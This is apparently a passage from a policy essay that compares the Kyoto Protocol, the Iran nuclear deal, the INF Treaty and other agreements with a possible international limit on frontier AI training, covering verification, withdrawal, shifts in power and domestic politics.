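The Kyoto Protocol required industrial countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5% below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. Members published their emissions every year, and teams of experts reviewed the figures. This made compliance fairly easy to check, and secret cheating caused almost none of the protocol's problems.

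The Kyoto Protocol set no emissions limits for developing countries, including China, which became the largest emitter before the first targets took effect. In July 1997, months before negotiators finished the text, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement with such an exemption. The Clinton administration signed the protocol anyway but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

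Canada had ratified the Kyoto Protocol but fell far short of its emissions target. It gave notice in December 2011 and left a year later, about two weeks before the first commitment period ended. Its government said staying would have meant buying about C$14 billion of emission credits. The protocol's penalty would not have stopped Canada. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period, but it could refuse to accept a target for that period. Japan and Russia stayed in the protocol but refused targets for the next period.

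The 36 countries that took part in the Kyoto Protocol to the end of its first period all met their emissions targets, nine of them by using credits, but world emissions still rose.

### The Iran nuclear deal

Under the 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran limited uranium enrichment to 3.67%, far below weapons grade, and kept no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. These limits, which were to last 15 years, lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. In return, the other governments lifted many of their sanctions. The IAEA had wide access to Iran's nuclear sites and repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits.

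American politics changed while Iran was still complying with the nuclear deal. President Obama had not submitted the deal as a treaty because he could not have won two-thirds of the Senate. A majority of senators opposed it, but his supporters had enough votes to block a resolution of disapproval. President Trump left the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He objected that its limits would expire and that it didn't cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups.

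Inspectors could verify that Iran was complying with the 2015 nuclear deal, but the deal also depended on American presidents thinking it was worth keeping. After the United States withdrew in 2018, Iran waited about a year before it began to exceed the deal's limits. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and UN sanctions returned that September after three European governments triggered them.

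### The intermediate-range missile treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases at short notice and kept a permanent post outside one missile factory in each country.

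Several features made this possible. The treaty banned a whole class of weapon, so finding a single missile was enough to prove a violation, and inspectors didn't need to count. The missiles had no civilian use. Each side also had other nuclear weapons that could reach the same targets, so neither gave up its deterrent. Politics mattered at least as much. Costlow points out that President Reagan's approach hardly changed between 1983 and 1987, whereas the Soviet Union got a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted a deal.

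The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty allowed inspections only until 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this and said American missile-defence launchers in Europe broke the treaty. The United States withdrew in August 2019. Continuing inspections after 2001 might not have prevented the violation, because inspectors could visit only declared sites and Russia could have tested the missile elsewhere.

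Costlow suggests that limits on long-range weapons in the 2010 New START treaty may have pushed Russia towards intermediate-range ones. The dates don't fit this well, since American intelligence officials traced Russia's new intermediate-range missile to the mid-2000s. The United States and Russia had another reason to lose interest in the INF Treaty, because China had never joined it and had built a large force of the missiles it banned. The treaty had worked while the two countries owned nearly all of those missiles.

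### Six conditions of failure

The table rates how far six conditions applied in each case. Historians could dispute several of these ratings.

| Condition | Baruch Plan | Naval treaty | Biological weapons | Kyoto | Iran deal | INF Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden cheating pays | Feared | A little | Yes | No | Feared | Yes |
| A key party stays out | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
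| Relative power shifts | Expected | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A side stops believing in the risk | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Domestic support goes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Terms are too vague to breach | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |

Whether a party would gain from secretly breaking an AI agreement depends on what the agreement limits. Large data centres are hard to hide, as battleships were, but AI research, like biology, is easy to disguise as something else. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison with the Biological Weapons Convention and warns that agreements on military AI may add little security without credible verification. The temptation to cheat could also be greater than it was for Soviet biologists, because a state might expect a secret AI advance to give it a lasting advantage.

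A limit on frontier training would have to include both the United States and China. A smaller country that stayed out would do less damage at first, but its companies could undercut members' companies, which would then lobby against the agreement. MIRI proposes that members ban imports of AI services from such countries. It also expects these countries' chips to wear out or become obsolete, so their computing capacity would shrink if members refused to sell them more. Neither measure would work well against China, which has a huge market of its own and makes chips.

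Shifts in power are the condition most likely to affect a lasting AI limit. Japan agreed to limit its fleet to three-fifths the size of the American one when it expected to fall further behind, and rejected the same ratio once it felt stronger. An agreement that preserved the American lead might likewise suit China only while China's chip industry lagged. An equal cap would instead require the United States to give up its lead from the first day. Regular reviews of the terms would help, though Japan's navy resented the result of the 1930 review. Reviews of an AI agreement would have to come much more often than every five years, because the American lead may be only a few months.

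The two countries would also face Baruch's problem of who goes first. Washington will want proof that inspections work before it gives up anything, and Beijing would be opening its laboratories while it was still behind. Smaller exchanges could reduce this risk. For example, each country might open one data centre to inspectors, and open the next only after both visits had gone well.

Domestic support is fragile in the United States, where a future president could drop the current understandings with China as easily as Trump dropped the Iran deal. Senate approval helps but doesn't guarantee that an agreement will last. Senators backed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty almost unanimously, and President Bush withdrew from it in 2002. Companies can also weaken support. According to Chatham House, the digital industry's annual spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in four years,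 to $175 million in 2025. China's leaders face no elections, but a faction inside an armed service can also turn a government against a treaty, as happened in Japan.

### The 2025 Paris statement

The older cases provide little evidence of how disbelief in the risk or vague terms affect agreements. The AI summit in Paris in February 2025 involved both. About sixty countries, including China, France and India, endorsed a statement calling for AI that is open, inclusive, ethical, safe and sustainable. The statement set no limits and created no inspections. The United States and Britain refused to sign.

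Vice-President JD Vance gave the American view at the summit. He said too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. He objected to foreign governments tightening rules on American technology companies and warned other countries against partnerships with authoritarian regimes.

The British government said it agreed with much of the statement but complained that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal adequately with the harder questions about national security. A spokesman denied that Britain was following the United States. Britain did sign separate summit statements on sustainability and cybersecurity.

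The two governments refused for nearly opposite reasons. The United States feared that the statement would lead to too much regulation, and Britain thought it said too little. Tougher language might have won over Britain, but new duties for companies would have pushed the United States further away. The refusals show that drafters can't count on getting everyone to join by asking for almost nothing.

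The two governments' refusal is weaker evidence about serious agreements. They lost little by refusing, and a broad text about inclusion and sustainability is very different from a narrow deal on accidents. Nineteen months later, the United States agreed to a channel with China for communicating about incidents.

Chatham House argues that international agreements can't proceed without a shared basic assessment of risk, and Trump's dismissal of catastrophe warnings as a hoax suggests that this is missing. A successful agreement may make it harder to agree on the risk, because if several years pass without a disaster, some leaders will conclude that the limits worked and others that there was never much danger. The parties to the Montreal Protocol could measure the ozone layer, but nobody has a comparable way to measure the chance that a future model will escape control.

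Vague terms, like those of the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions, can hide a disagreement for a while, but they don't reassure either side much. Outsiders can at least see when a party drops a clear promise, as they could when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Governments owned the warships and missiles they agreed to scrap, but private companies own most frontier AI. Zaidi and Dafoe expect these companies to keep advancing the science whatever governments do. The Kyoto Protocol is a closer parallel because it required states to change how private companies behaved. Canada withdrew partly because doing so was expensive.

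AI also has far more civilian value than most weapons. Limiting AI training could delay better medical tools, while destroying missiles involves no similar loss. The 1946 Baruch Plan tried to preserve the civilian benefits of atomic energy by giving an international authority the dangerous plants and letting countries use the rest under licence. A joint AI project could attempt something similar, but it would have to take over an existing industry, whereas there was almost no civilian atomic industry in 1946.

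States may also find limits on AI harder to accept than limits on nuclear weapons. Once a state can retaliate after any nuclear attack, extra warheads add little to its security, so it can accept a limit on their number. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. A state might therefore be dissatisfied with any limit on AI, however high.

AI changes quickly enough to make a slow treaty obsolete. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force a little over seven years after it was adopted. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of more than 2,000 in that time. Diplomats can move faster when leaders want them to. The Washington Naval Conference took about ninety days, although it dealt with ships, which everyone already understood.

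Some differences between 1946 and today favour an AI agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe describe relations between the great powers in 1946 as much closer to a zero-sum contest than today's, and think the powers now know more about each other. But Baruch was speaking less than a year after Hiroshima, and his audience had already seen the danger. An AI agreement may have to come before any comparable disaster, and Chatham House thinks durable rules may emerge only in response to a crisis.

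### Why these cases give no failure rate

All six of these efforts broke down or suffered serious violations, but five were included because they failed, so they don't show how often agreements between rivals fail. Helfer found that states rarely withdraw from treaties, which gives the impression that failure is rare, but most of the treaties he counted required far less of their members than a halt to frontier AI would. His measure also misses secret cheating, so it would count the Biological Weapons Convention as a success.

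Even a complete count of relevant agreements would be small. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds just over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, and only two other major arms agreements of that kind since the Second World War. Even if there were 15 in all and every one had held, a true failure rate of 18% would produce that record about one time in twenty. The agreements aren't independent trials either, because many involve the same two governments. Counting treaties also misses cases where states have held back without one, as they have with neutron bombs.

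It is also not obvious what should count as failure. The Washington Naval Treaty lasted about 14 years and the INF Treaty 31. An AI pause that lasted as long as either would succeed if researchers needed five years to make the next models safe, but fail if they needed fifty.
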